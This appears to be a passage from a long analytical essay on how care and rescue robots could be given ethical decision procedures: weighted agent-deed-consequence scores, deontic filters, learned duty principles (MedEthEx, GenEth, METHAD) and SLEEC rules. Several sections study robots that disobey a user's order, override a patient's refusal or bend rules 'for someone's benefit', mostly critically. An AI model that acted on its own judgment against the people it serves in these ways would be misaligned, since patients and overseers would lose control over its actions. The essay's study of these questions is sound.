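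Later work makes the weights look even less stable. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists about everyday driving. One story, about a mother driving her child to school, varied whether she was caring or abusive, whether she stopped at a yellow light or sped up to beat the red, and whether she arrived on time or had a minor collision. About half the ethicists read the stories and the rest watched them as video clips. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who watched rated following the traffic rules 1.7 points higher than breaking them, while those who read rated it 1.4 points lower. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation. In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen, and agent, deed and consequence all had the expected effect.

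The driver's character had the strongest effect in both studies, perhaps because the stories described it so vividly. A designer who took weights from the ethicists' written answers would reward the robot for breaking rules. The participants were also onlookers judging human drivers, and people may not want a robot to choose the way they judge a stranger.

### The formula and the collapsed building

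Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, a paper that Dubljević co-wrote, turned the model into a formula:

M = A·WA + D·WD + C·WC

M is the moral value of an option. A, D and C are the scores from 1 to 5 that the machine gives the option for agent, deed and consequence. The programmer or user sets the weights WA, WD and WC, which must sum to 1. M therefore lies between 1 and 5, and the option with the highest M is best. The formula only evaluates options, so another program has to generate an option such as "call staff, then press on the wound" before the robot can choose it.

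The paper illustrates the formula with a partly collapsed building that could come down completely at any moment. A rescue robot finds a conscious person whose leg is stuck under debris and an unconscious person with a bleeding head wound. Two more victims lie deeper in the wreckage, but the robot doesn't know that. Pflanzer and colleagues compare three scenarios:

1. The robot amputates without the conscious person's consent and takes both people out. They recover, but the two others die.
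2. The robot amputates with consent and suggests searching further. The person orders it to take both of them out first, and it obeys. The outcome is the same.
3. The robot amputates with consent, disobeys the same order and searches further. All four victims recover.

| Scenario | A | D | C | M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No consent, no search | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
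| 2. Consent, obeys the order | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 3. Consent, disobeys and searches | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Pflanzer and colleagues conclude that a robot able to compute all three scenarios would choose to search. The weights hardly affect this result. Scenario 3 scores one point lower than scenario 2 for agent and two points higher for consequence, so it wins whenever 2WC is greater than WA. Obedience (scenario 2) wins only if the programmer gives agent more than twice the weight of consequence. For example, with weights of 0.6 for agent and 0.2 each for deed and consequence, scenario 2 scores 4.4 and scenario 3 scores 4.2.

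The deed scores are harder to defend. The amputation gets D = 4 both with and without consent, although the person is awake in both cases and the robot could have asked. The paper gives scenario 1 a 4 because the robot used the most efficient method of possibly saving both people. It gives scenario 2 a 4 because consent made the deed good, but the robot did not save more people. Both reasons include results, which C already covers. Because the two scores are equal, a robot that maximises M gains nothing under D by asking before amputating the leg.

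According to a note in the paper, the scores are arbitrary examples, so a designer can set stricter ones. If an amputation without consent scored D = 1, scenario 1's overall score would drop from 3.6 to 2.7 under the first weights. But the formula does not require the stricter score, and the paper provides no scale for deciding what deserves a 1 or a 4.

The agent score, A, has a different problem. The same robot would carry out every option, so if A measured the robot's character, it would be equal for all of them and would not affect the comparison. A differs between options in the example because Pflanzer and colleagues use it to reward the robot for obeying orders and giving full information. These are features of what the robot does, so A works as a second deed score. Rewarding obedience also raises the score for giving in to a patient who shouts at the robot.

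### Deciding before the outcome is known

Scenario 3 gets C = 5 because the search succeeded, which the robot could not have known when it decided. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that either the machine should predict consequences with an acceptable degree of error or people should score them afterwards. Scoring them afterwards can only evaluate the robot, because it has already acted.

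The effect of predicting the outcome is easy to calculate. The published scores fit a simple rule, C = 1 + the number of survivors, so a failed search in which the building falls on everyone would score C = 1. If p is the probability that the search succeeds, the expected consequence score is 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p. With the first weights, searching is then worth

M = 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.4(1 + 4p) = 2.8 + 1.6p

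This exceeds the 3.9 for obeying only if p is above 1.1/1.6, or about 0.69. With the second weights, p has to be above about 0.58. In a building that might collapse at any moment, a robot could easily estimate a lower chance than that, and then it should leave.

The 3 for scenario 2 also depends on hindsight, because the robot loses points for two victims it had no way of detecting. Suppose the robot assigns equal probabilities to there being two more victims inside and there being none, and that getting everyone out scores 5 however many there are. Leaving now then has an expected consequence score of 4 and a total of 4.3, and the search is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.94. The formula can handle all this, but its recommendation has changed from "search" to "almost certainly leave" even though the weights are the same.

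### Trading a refusal for a better result

Suppose a designer corrects the deed scores so that overriding a patient's valid refusal gets D = 1. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a robot that overrides the refusal and achieves the best outcome, with scores of 4, 1 and 5, gets

0.8 + 0.2 + 3.0 = 4.0

A robot that respects the refusal and accepts a middling outcome, with scores of 5, 5 and 3, gets

1.0 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 3.8

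The robot therefore treats the patient against their will. With the first weights, the totals are 3.5 and 4.2, and it respects the refusal. So whether a patient can refuse treatment depends on the weight somebody chose to give outcomes in general, and English law doesn't allow a refusal to be weighed against outcomes in this way.

Raising the weight of the deed does not solve the problem. To guarantee that an option with D = 1 never beats one with D = 5, WD has to be more than half, because the option with the worse deed could score four points higher on both other scores. But with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, one deed point counts for as much as three consequence points. If touching an unresponsive patient's shoulder without permission lowered the deed score by one point, the robot might let the patient deteriorate instead.

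The scores are also more precise than the judgements behind them. If 3 means "fair" and 5 means "very good", the scores only establish an order. Multiplying and adding them assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that a step in deed always counts as much as the same number of steps in consequence. If the raters gave the middling outcome a 4 instead of a 3, it would still rank between the worst outcome and the best, but respecting the refusal would score 4.4 and beat the option that scores 4.0. The decision switches when the middling outcome scores 3.33, and probably no rater could tell an outcome of 3.3 from one of 3.4.

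Designers can reduce this problem by tying the scores to something countable, such as the number of survivors in the collapsed building. That works for consequences only up to the top of the scale, since four survivors and forty would both score 5. It is much less clear what a designer could count to score how bad it is to ignore a refusal.

### Considerations that do not simply add up

The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a more basic objection to this kind of sum in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). Adding works only if each consideration contributes the same amount whatever else is true of the situation, but one consideration can change how much another counts. For example, killing someone usually seems worse than letting them die, but this difference may disappear in cases of self-defence.

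Dubljević's example of the nurse who lies to a demanding patient fits Kagan's objection well. The North Carolina State University release says that the three factors interact, but the formula contains no interaction. Lying can still come out ahead. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, lying might score 5, 1 and 5, for a total of 4.2, and telling the truth 5, 5 and 3, for 3.8. But the lie lowers the total by 4WD, the same amount as if the nurse had lied to go home early. The good outcome compensates for the lie without making it less bad. Many people would probably say that her reason for lying changes what kind of lie it is.

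The 2022 paper's summary of the model makes the problem worse, because under it a judgement is negative if some or all of the components are negative. The nurse would then be judged negatively whatever the weights. In the 2018 version, the judgement can be positive despite a bad deed if the agent and the result are good.

The experiments also found interactions, though not always the kind the nurse's case suggests. In the hijacking story, crippling the thief instead of calming him lowered the rating by about one point less when the others on board survived than when they died. A good result made a questionable deed count for less, as in the nurse's case. In the syphilis story, good character made the lie look worse. Lying lowered the loyal husband's rating more than the unfaithful husband's, with a difference of 1.2 points in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second. In *Cooperative behavior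 in the workplace* (2023), neither good intentions nor good consequences appeared to affect people's judgement when the deed was bad, whereas in a weighted sum they would always raise the total.

A defender of the formula can reply that a sum is a decent approximation. Adding interactions between pairs of components to the statistical models of Dubljević and colleagues raised the share of variation explained only from 34.1% to 34.9% for the hijacking, and from 47.4% to 50.1% for syphilis in the second experiment. Some of the interaction in the hijacking story may also come from the rating scale, because the version in which everything was good already scored about 9 out of 10, leaving little room for another good feature to raise the score.

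This is a fair reply if the aim is to predict average opinion about ordinary cases. It is weaker for a care robot, because the formula makes mistakes where one consideration should completely cancel another. If it gets 95 routine decisions right but forces treatment on a patient who has validly refused, it has got the most important decision wrong.

### Human-set weights and deontic logic

Pflanzer and colleagues intend a human to set the weights and supervise the system. One formula could then serve people with different moral views, and developers would not have to wait for philosophers to agree on a theory. Leaving aside who should have that authority, this is a sensible response to the changing weights in the experiments, since a disaster team could give consequences more weight than a care home does. It does not answer Kagan's objection, because no choice of weights in a sum can make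 one consideration stop another from counting.

A 2025 version by Daniel Shussett and Dubljević comes closer by restating the model in deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes this as the branch of symbolic logic concerned with notions such as permitted, forbidden and obligatory, and with what follows from them. In a common notation, O(x) means that doing x is obligatory. An act is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, written O(not x), and permitted if it is not forbidden. A designer could write O(not treat) for a patient with a valid refusal, and no good outcome could then justify treating them.

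NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* gives the example of a traffic-light system that should prioritize an ambulance with flashing lights, but not a driver who has put flashing lights on an ordinary car to save time. Only the ambulance's request is legitimate. Similarly, the conscious man's demand could count as a legitimate request for treatment but not as a legitimate claim to go first.

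Logic can only derive conclusions from its inputs, however, so someone or something still has to establish that the flashing lights are fake, or that the silent patient is in danger. As Respess and colleagues describe the plan for Sava, the model first weighs agent, deed and consequence to form a judgement, and deontic logic then expresses the solution as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. If the steps run in that order, any mistake in the weighing will carry over into the logical conclusion. A robot whose sum favoured overriding the refusal by 4.0 to 3.8 would treat overriding it as obligatory. Shussett named simulations across several technologies as the next step, so in October 2025 there was not yet any evidence on how the logical version behaves.

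### Filtering options before scoring them

Alternatively, the robot can remove every option that breaks a hard constraint before scoring the rest. In the refusal example, this removes the option with scores of 4, 1 and 5, so the robot respects the refusal whatever the weights. A sum alone always selects an option, even when all of them are terrible, but if the filter removes every option, the robot has a clear reason to hand the decision to staff.

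The workplace experiment suggests that people sometimes judge in a similar way, since a bad deed seemed to determine their judgment regardless of anything else. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) reports the best test for machines so far, a simulation of when a rescue robot should depart from the task its user gave it.

The simulated robot moves around a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, each of whom it must reach within 45 units of time. The user assigns the robot one victim. It can carry two people at once to a safe haven, and on the way it may notice other victims within five cells. Five square hazard zones represent dangers such as fire or flooding, and entering one breaks a rule. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested five designs on the same 1,000 random maps. The designs that consider detours use a utility score, which adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for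 each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and hazard exposure.

The percentages below come from a version in which crossing a hazard zone broke the rule but cost no extra time.

| Design | When it makes a detour for another victim | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Never, and it ignores the hazard rule | 100% |
| Utilitarian | If the detour raises the utility score | 63.3% |
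| Deontic | Never, and it keeps out of hazard zones | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | If the rule allows it and it raises the score | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | If the rule allows it, it raises the score and the assigned victim can still be saved | 81.1% |

The three designs with a hazard filter never broke the rule, which a weighted sum cannot guarantee. However, the deontic robot failed to save the assigned victim on 19% of the maps, while the amoral robot always succeeded by driving straight through the hazards. The hazards did no harm in this version, so the rule prevented those rescues without any benefit. When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues made each hazard cell take six units of time to enter instead of one, the deontic robot saved the assigned victim 81.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the amoral robot. Whether a hard constraint helps or hinders rescue can therefore depend on whether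 what it forbids is dangerous.

The filter alone was not enough either, because the utilitarian-deontic robot kept to the rule but still abandoned its assigned victim on about half the maps. The dutiful robot, which also checks that the original rescue remains possible, did much better and rescued more people in total, 1.54 per map against 1.36.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues take this as evidence that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. But the designs without that check may have done badly because their utility score only compares the situation now with the situation just after picking up the nearby victim. A pick-up five steps away over clear ground looks worthwhile because it gains 50 points and loses about 5 for time. If the assigned victim dies twenty steps later as a result, the comparison leaves out that loss of 100 points. A robot that estimated the number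 of survivors at the end of the mission might avoid most of these mistakes without any notion of duty. So the simulation clearly shows that filters work as guarantees, but it is weaker evidence that scoring consequences leads robots to neglect their commitments.

### The two patients, scored both ways

In the illustrative figures used earlier, the expected number of survivors is 1.78 if the robot treats the unconscious patient first and 1.49 if it treats the conscious man first. If no survivors scores 1 and two survivors scores 5, the consequence score is C = 1 + 2 × the expected number of survivors, which gives 4.56 for treating the unconscious patient first and 3.98 for treating the conscious man first.

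As in the collapsed-building example, the robot gets an agent score of 5 for obeying the man and 4 for disobeying him. A cautious designer might give a deed score of 5 for treating a willing patient and 3 for touching someone who has not consented.

| Option | A | D | C | M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious patient first | 4 | 3 | 4.56 | 3.92 | 4.14 |
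| Conscious man first | 5 | 5 | 3.98 | 4.59 | 4.39 |

With either set of weights, the robot goes to the man who is shouting. If the agent and deed have equal weights, the unconscious patient comes first only when WC exceeds about 0.72. Even if the designer ignores consent, as in the published example, and gives both deeds a 4, the man still scores higher under the first weights, by 4.29 to 4.22, because the single point for obedience outweighs 29 extra survivors in every hundred emergencies.

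Filtering the options before scoring them can correct this, but only with the right filter. In the rescue simulation, the filter allowed a detour if the victim was outside the hazard zones. If a care robot's filter allowed treatment only with consent, the robot would go to the man again. The filter should instead remove only treatment that a patient has validly refused, a much smaller category than treatment without consent. If no refusal is on record, both options pass this filter.

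The designer can take consent out of the deed score, because the filter already covers it and counting it again would penalise the unconscious patient for being unconscious. The designer should also remove obedience, since the man has no say over the other patient's place in the queue. Both options then score 5 for agent and deed, and only the consequences differ. Treating the unconscious patient first scores higher, by 4.82 to 4.59 with the first weights and 4.74 to 4.39 with the second, and would score higher with any positive weight on consequences.

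The robot gets the right answer here mostly because of what the designer chose to score, not because of the formula. With consent and obedience left out of the score, the sum only repeats the comparison of expected survivors. The formula would matter more if the options differed in smaller ways, for instance if the robot could reach the unconscious patient sooner by lying to the man about when it would return. The robot would then face the same dilemma as the nurse, and the designer would have to decide whether a lie belongs in the filter or in the score.

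## Learning a decision principle from judged cases

Asking people directly for the weights in a score doesn't seem to work well. In the experiment behind *The four principles*, participants compared the importance of several principles of medical ethics in the abstract. Avoiding harm got about twice the weight of any other principle, but the weights did not predict what participants chose in concrete scenarios. People may find it easier to judge a case than to put a number on a principle. A designer can instead collect ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and have a program look for a principle that fits them.

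### Duties that can give way

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties and should try to fulfil each one, but that any of them can be overridden by a stronger duty. He called these prima facie duties and listed seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. When two duties conflict, Ross tells people to use their intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets anyone favour whichever duty suits them.

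Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, set out to supply the missing procedure. Their system, MedEthEx, advises only on whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a treatment the worker recommended or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment is not an option.

An ethicist gives each of the two actions a level from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction) for three duties. For non-maleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. The beneficence scale works the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. Like valid consent, a fully autonomous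 decision must be informed and free from outside pressure, but it must also be free from inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The system learned from four cases. The levels in the table are for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
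| Refuses medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Has incurable cancer, denies it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts the levels of one action from those of the other. In the antibiotic case, accepting differs from trying again by −4, −4 and +3. These differences make a positive example, and the same numbers with the signs reversed make a negative one. Inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules, then looks for conditions that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It found four, with N, B and A standing for the differences in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy.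 One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

1. A ≥ 3
2. N ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
3. N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
4. B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

The four conditions mean that the worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some preventable harm or a large loss of benefit. The program learned this rule from judged cases. The dilemma has only 18 possible combinations of levels, and the conditions also decide the 14 that were not among those cases.

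No weighted sum of these levels with positive weights could give the same verdicts. Let n, b and a be the weights of the three duties. Accepting the religious refusal requires 3a > 4n + 4b, and challenging the cancer patient requires n + b > a. Together these give 3a > 4a, so a would have to be negative and respect for autonomy would count against an action. But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, suitable weights would exist. With the rules, a designer doesn't need to know in advance how widely to space the levels.

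### Reminder robots and GenEth

The Andersons next gave a Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot, a learned principle that determines how often it reminds a patient to take a medicine and when it tells an overseer, such as a doctor, that the patient isn't complying. In Scientific American, they also imagine two residents who want the television remote at the same time. The robot gives it to the woman who missed her programme the day before and explains that this is fair. The remote case was still theoretical, and taking turns would be a poor way to choose between a bleeding patient and an angry one.

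A later eldercare robot runs the method continuously. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a loop in which the robot uses its perceptions to fill in a table of six possible actions and their levels for seven duties. It then uses the principle to select the ethically preferable action and performs it. The robot can perceive that a person has been immobile for a long time, so a patient can change what it does without asking for anything. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) reports a virtual and a physical version.

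GenEth is the Andersons' general tool for producing such principles. Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain it with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist says to leave the driver alone. Taking control scores −1 for the driver's autonomy, +1 for keeping to the speed limit and −1 for preventing imminent harm, while leaving the driver alone scores the opposite on each. GenEth starts from a principle so general that it prefers every action to every other, and narrows it until it no longer gives any verdict the ethicist rejects.

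The tool also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical levels but opposite verdicts, either somebody made a mistake, or the description leaves something out and the ethicist has to add a duty or widen a scale. Suppose two residents can both safely wait, and ethicists say the robot can visit either first. In a second case with the same levels, they say it must visit one resident first because it promised to come back to her. The contradiction would show that the robot needs a duty to keep promises.

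To test the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists and compared their answers with the system's. The dilemmas covered medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the dilemmas were also training cases. This overlap matters less than it would in an ordinary test of machine learning, because the four outside ethicists had not supplied the training verdicts and could have rejected them.

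Refused treatment was the most contested of the four domains. Anderson and Anderson respond that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This is awkward for a care robot, which has to decide when to act without consent as well as how to choose between patients.

### METHAD

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, a program meant to cover many kinds of clinical dilemma. They point out that the Andersons had chosen a question with a fairly settled answer, since the law already protects a competent patient's right to refuse. METHAD uses 20 inputs to advise for or against a medical intervention. These include the likely gain or loss in life expectancy and quality of life, the patient's willingness to take risks, their capacity to make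 decisions, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of weighted links between nodes that each represent a named concept, such as "decisional capacity" or "autonomy". At each step, a node multiplies each value it receives by the weight of the link, adds up the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The process repeats until the values settle. An output of at least 0.5 counts as a recommendation to intervene.

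A genetic algorithm set the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the known verdicts, combines them and makes occasional random changes. The verdicts were for 69 cases from the medical-ethics literature. Where a book gave no verdict, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide.

METHAD's output matched the verdicts in 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of the cases it had not. Each test set contained a third of the cases, so 75% is about 17 out of 23. How good 75% is depends on how many verdicts favoured treatment, because a program that always recommended treatment would match all of those.

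METHAD's most serious mistake involved competent refusals. When a capable patient turned down a very beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, the program's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the verdict, which pushed it towards treating patients against their will. Many of the other cases paired a large medical gain and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the program applied this pattern to refusals too. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy decides the matter. A team can correct such a system once it has noticed the fault, and this fault was easy to notice because textbooks give the right answer.

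The journal published several critical commentaries with the paper. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compared METHAD with Dubljević's own Agent-Deed-Consequence model. The title of another, by Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), called it "a technically sweet solution to a non-problem". This criticism has some force in a hospital with an ethics committee and a few days to deliberate. A robot alone with a bleeding patient has neither, but it also cannot fill in most of the 20 inputs.

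Progress since 2025 has been modest. Meier and colleagues wrote that robust recommendations would need hundreds of new cases, but *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, from April 2025, still describes METHAD with its original 69 cases. *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis* (Zakaria, 2026) added a step to fuzzy cognitive maps that lets experts correct the links after the program has adjusted them to the data. The system is for diagnosis, but the same step might have let METHAD's ethicists strengthen the influence of a refusal without inventing more cases.

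### Robots that look up expert opinions

A robot can also keep the judged cases themselves and consult the most similar ones when it has to decide. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues store cases from several ethical theories because people don't agree on which theory is correct.

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) uses stored opinions to decide when a robot may break a rule for someone's benefit. In its example, a resident who lives alone tells her monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom. Her visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, but this time she doesn't come out. The robot can wait outside, go in or go to its charger.

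Fixed rules first mark each action as allowed or forbidden. The robot then estimates the effect of each action on the resident's autonomy and wellbeing and on its own availability, and looks up the three most similar cases in a knowledge base that an experienced care practitioner checked. The robot also has a "character", here a priority from 1 to 10 for each value. The designers set wellbeing at 9 and each of the others at 3. The robot favours breaking a rule only if both the stored opinions and its character support it.

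In simulation, a robot that only followed the rules never went in, even when the resident never came out. A utilitarian robot went in after a long wait. The rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes, which is probably soon enough to help if she has fallen. But when the resident was just slow and needed 20 minutes, the rule-bending robot intruded unnecessarily, and the other two robots did better.

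No set of stored cases can remove this error, because at 15 minutes the robot has the same information in both situations. If the lengths of her visits follow a normal distribution, about one visit in six lasts longer than 15 minutes, so the robot would walk in on her nearly every day. The simulation doesn't include the obvious remedy, a fourth action in which the robot knocks and asks whether she is all right.

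Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) extended the idea of character into a design inspired by virtue ethics that lets care home managers tune a robot to local expectations. They gave a simulated medication robot stored expert opinions and four character profiles, ran it through six cases and had two ethicists rate its behaviour. Two raters can spot an absurd decision, but they cannot establish which profile suits which home. Tuning also brings back the problem of choosing numbers by hand, since someone still has to assign values such as 9 for wellbeing.

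### The two patients as a duty table

Suppose the robot in the two-patient case used MedEthEx's principle. Going to the unconscious patient first scores +2 for preventing severe harm, −1 for delaying some relief for the conscious man and −1 for disregarding what he wants. Going to the conscious man first scores −2, +1 and +1. The differences are 4, −2 and −2, which meet the principle's third condition, so the robot goes to the unconscious patient first.

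But the man is awake and knows what he wants, so a literal scorer could call his demand fully autonomous and give compliance a +2. Going to him then scores 3 points higher on autonomy than the alternative, so the first condition holds and the robot leaves the other patient bleeding. In the training cases, a fully autonomous decision always concerned the patient's own body and rightly took priority. The program cannot distinguish a demand to go first from that kind of decision.

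A principle for this robot therefore needs separate duties for meeting demands and respecting refusals. The levels below are illustrative.

| Action | Prevent harm | Meet a demand | Respect a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious patient first | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Conscious man first | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Four judged cases are enough to determine the order. The numbers are the differences in favour of the preferred action, and most ethicists would probably accept the verdicts.

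| Judged case | Preferred action | Harm | Demand | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-patient case | Unconscious patient first | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Both patients can safely wait and one asks to go first | The one who asks | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The unconscious patient has validly refused this treatment | Conscious man first | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting would do the unconscious patient only moderate harm | Unconscious patient first | 2 | −2 | 0 |

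A program that learned only from the first case might conclude that preventing harm is all that matters, and would then treat a patient who had validly refused. The third case rules this out. Without the fourth, the program could prefer both orders at once when the harm is moderate, because nothing would tell it how much harm a demand can outweigh. With all four, one principle that fits prefers an action if any of these holds:

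1. refusal ≥ 1
2. harm ≥ 1 and refusal ≥ −1
3. harm ≥ −1, demand ≥ −1 and refusal ≥ −1

This amounts to a ranking in which the robot first respects valid refusals, then goes to whoever would suffer more from waiting, and considers requests only when the harm is equal. A designer could easily have written this ranking by hand, so learning adds little here. Learning could be more useful for combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but the program also has the least evidence about those.

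Whoever scores the table's harm column implicitly chooses between greatest benefit and worst-off first, before the program starts learning. In the earlier variant, the unconscious patient is more ill but the man would lose more by waiting. A scorer who looks at loss from waiting would give the man the higher harm level, while one who looks at how ill each patient is would give it to the unconscious patient.

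### Scoring a silent patient's autonomy

MedEthEx never gives autonomy a 0 or a −2, because its patients can always speak and nobody forces treatment on them. Scoring a case with an unconscious patient requires at least one of these levels, and which one is used can determine whether the robot helps.

In the case of the patient who is alone and bleeding from the arm, the robot must choose between treating and leaving. Treating scores 4 points higher than leaving on each of non-maleficence and beneficence. Under MedEthEx's principle, the robot treats the patient if both actions score 0 for autonomy. It also does so if touching the patient without consent scores −2 and leaving scores 0. But if the designer interprets silence as a wish for the robot to stay away, and scores leaving +1 instead of 0, the difference in autonomy becomes −3. None of the conditions for treating is then met, so the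 robot leaves the patient untreated.

Scoring both actions 0 seems right when nobody knows the patient's wishes, since neither action follows or defies a choice. Treating should score −2, and not treating +2, only when the patient has validly refused. Similarly, METHAD's recommendation is supposed to depend only on beneficence and non-maleficence when the patient's wishes are entirely unknown. METHAD also accounts for advance directives and surrogates, so it is better suited than MedEthEx to deciding whether the robot may treat this patient.

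Neither system can decide whom to treat first, because both leave out justice. The Andersons postponed it, hoping bioethicists would turn out to agree about it. Meier and colleagues found too little agreement on what makes a distribution of care fair, so METHAD considers one patient at a time.

### Whose verdicts, and about which duties

Four training cases were enough for MedEthEx because the dilemma had few possible cases. Three duties with nine possible differences each give 729 combinations, of which only 18 could occur. The eldercare robot has about seven duties, which on the same scale would give nearly 4.8 million combinations. No panel of ethicists could judge more than a small fraction of these, so the program has to extrapolate to the rest. Anderson and colleagues admit that a learned condition can be "somewhat speculative" where it extends beyond its training case, but they assume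 it holds until somebody finds a counterexample. This is reasonable for a program that advises a doctor, who can reject bad advice, but a robot might act on a faulty condition before anyone finds the counterexample.

The method also needs ethicists to agree, and Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, doubts that they are the right people to ask. Ethicists disagree far more than experts in other fields do, and she thinks moral decisions should be accountable to the people they affect. She also objects that three duties are too few for elder care, which involves privacy, dignity and the difference between physical health and mental wellbeing. Finally, she objects that a learned principle applies to all patients in the same way, although one resident may welcome frequent checks that another finds insulting.

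Some later work addresses which duties to include. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the concerns that arise with robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and had two focus groups of technology ethicists validate a list of relevant values. A designer could use it as a checklist before collecting cases, though it too rests on experts' opinions. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues, more radically, that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to satisfice expected welfare, which means bringing about a good enough outcome. Judged cases may not settle whether one duty is enough, because a single duty and a list of several can give the same verdict on a case.

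Misselhorn would instead interview older people about what matters to them in care, then have each user choose between options in a series of scenarios. The robot would build a profile of that user's values and keep adjusting it as the user commented on its decisions. This could work well in the case of the bathroom door, where the resident bears both the risk and the intrusion. It would not help with the two patients, because the conscious man's profile might put his own comfort first, and he should not decide how much the other patient's life counts.

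## Rules with exceptions, and how they are checked and enforced

A designer can write the rules by hand instead of learning a principle from judged cases. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are written so that nurses, lawyers and patients can read them and a program can check them. Beverley Townsend of the University of York and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, and several groups have since built tools for it.

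### From a principle to a rule

A SLEEC rule starts from a principle that is too abstract to program, such as respect for autonomy. As Calinescu and colleagues describe it, people who know the setting first choose a proxy, a more concrete stand-in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy might be getting a person's assent before the robot acts. Engineers then match the proxy to a capability of the robot, such as speech recognition that can tell whether the person agreed. If the robot lacks a suitable capability, they have to add one or change the rule. If nothing works, Calinescu and colleagues think the developers should cancel the robot, and they consider this a good outcome.

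The rule has the form "when A then B unless C". A is an event that the robot detects, B is what it must then do, often within a time limit, and C is a defeater, which can cancel the response or replace it with another. Another defeater can follow the first. In the standard example, a care-home robot must open the curtains when a resident asks. If she is undressed, the robot keeps them closed and explains why. If she is also highly distressed, the robot opens them.

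A defeater can make a consideration stop counting, which a weight in a sum cannot do. Under the curtains rule, the resident's request has no effect while she is undressed and calm, however much she wants the light. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) cites Kagan's objection to adding up moral considerations as a reason for working out with people how the considerations interact.

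### Two readings of "unless"

"Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the sentence only suggests this, because a speaker can add without contradiction that she may join remotely from Rome. They translate "B unless C" as "if not C, then B", which leaves open what happens when C is true. The words "in which case" fill that gap. A rule with trigger A, response B, and two exceptions C₁ and C₂ with responses B₁ and B₂ then means:

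- if A and not C₁, do B
- if A and C₁ and not C₂, do B₁
- if A and C₁ and C₂, do B₂

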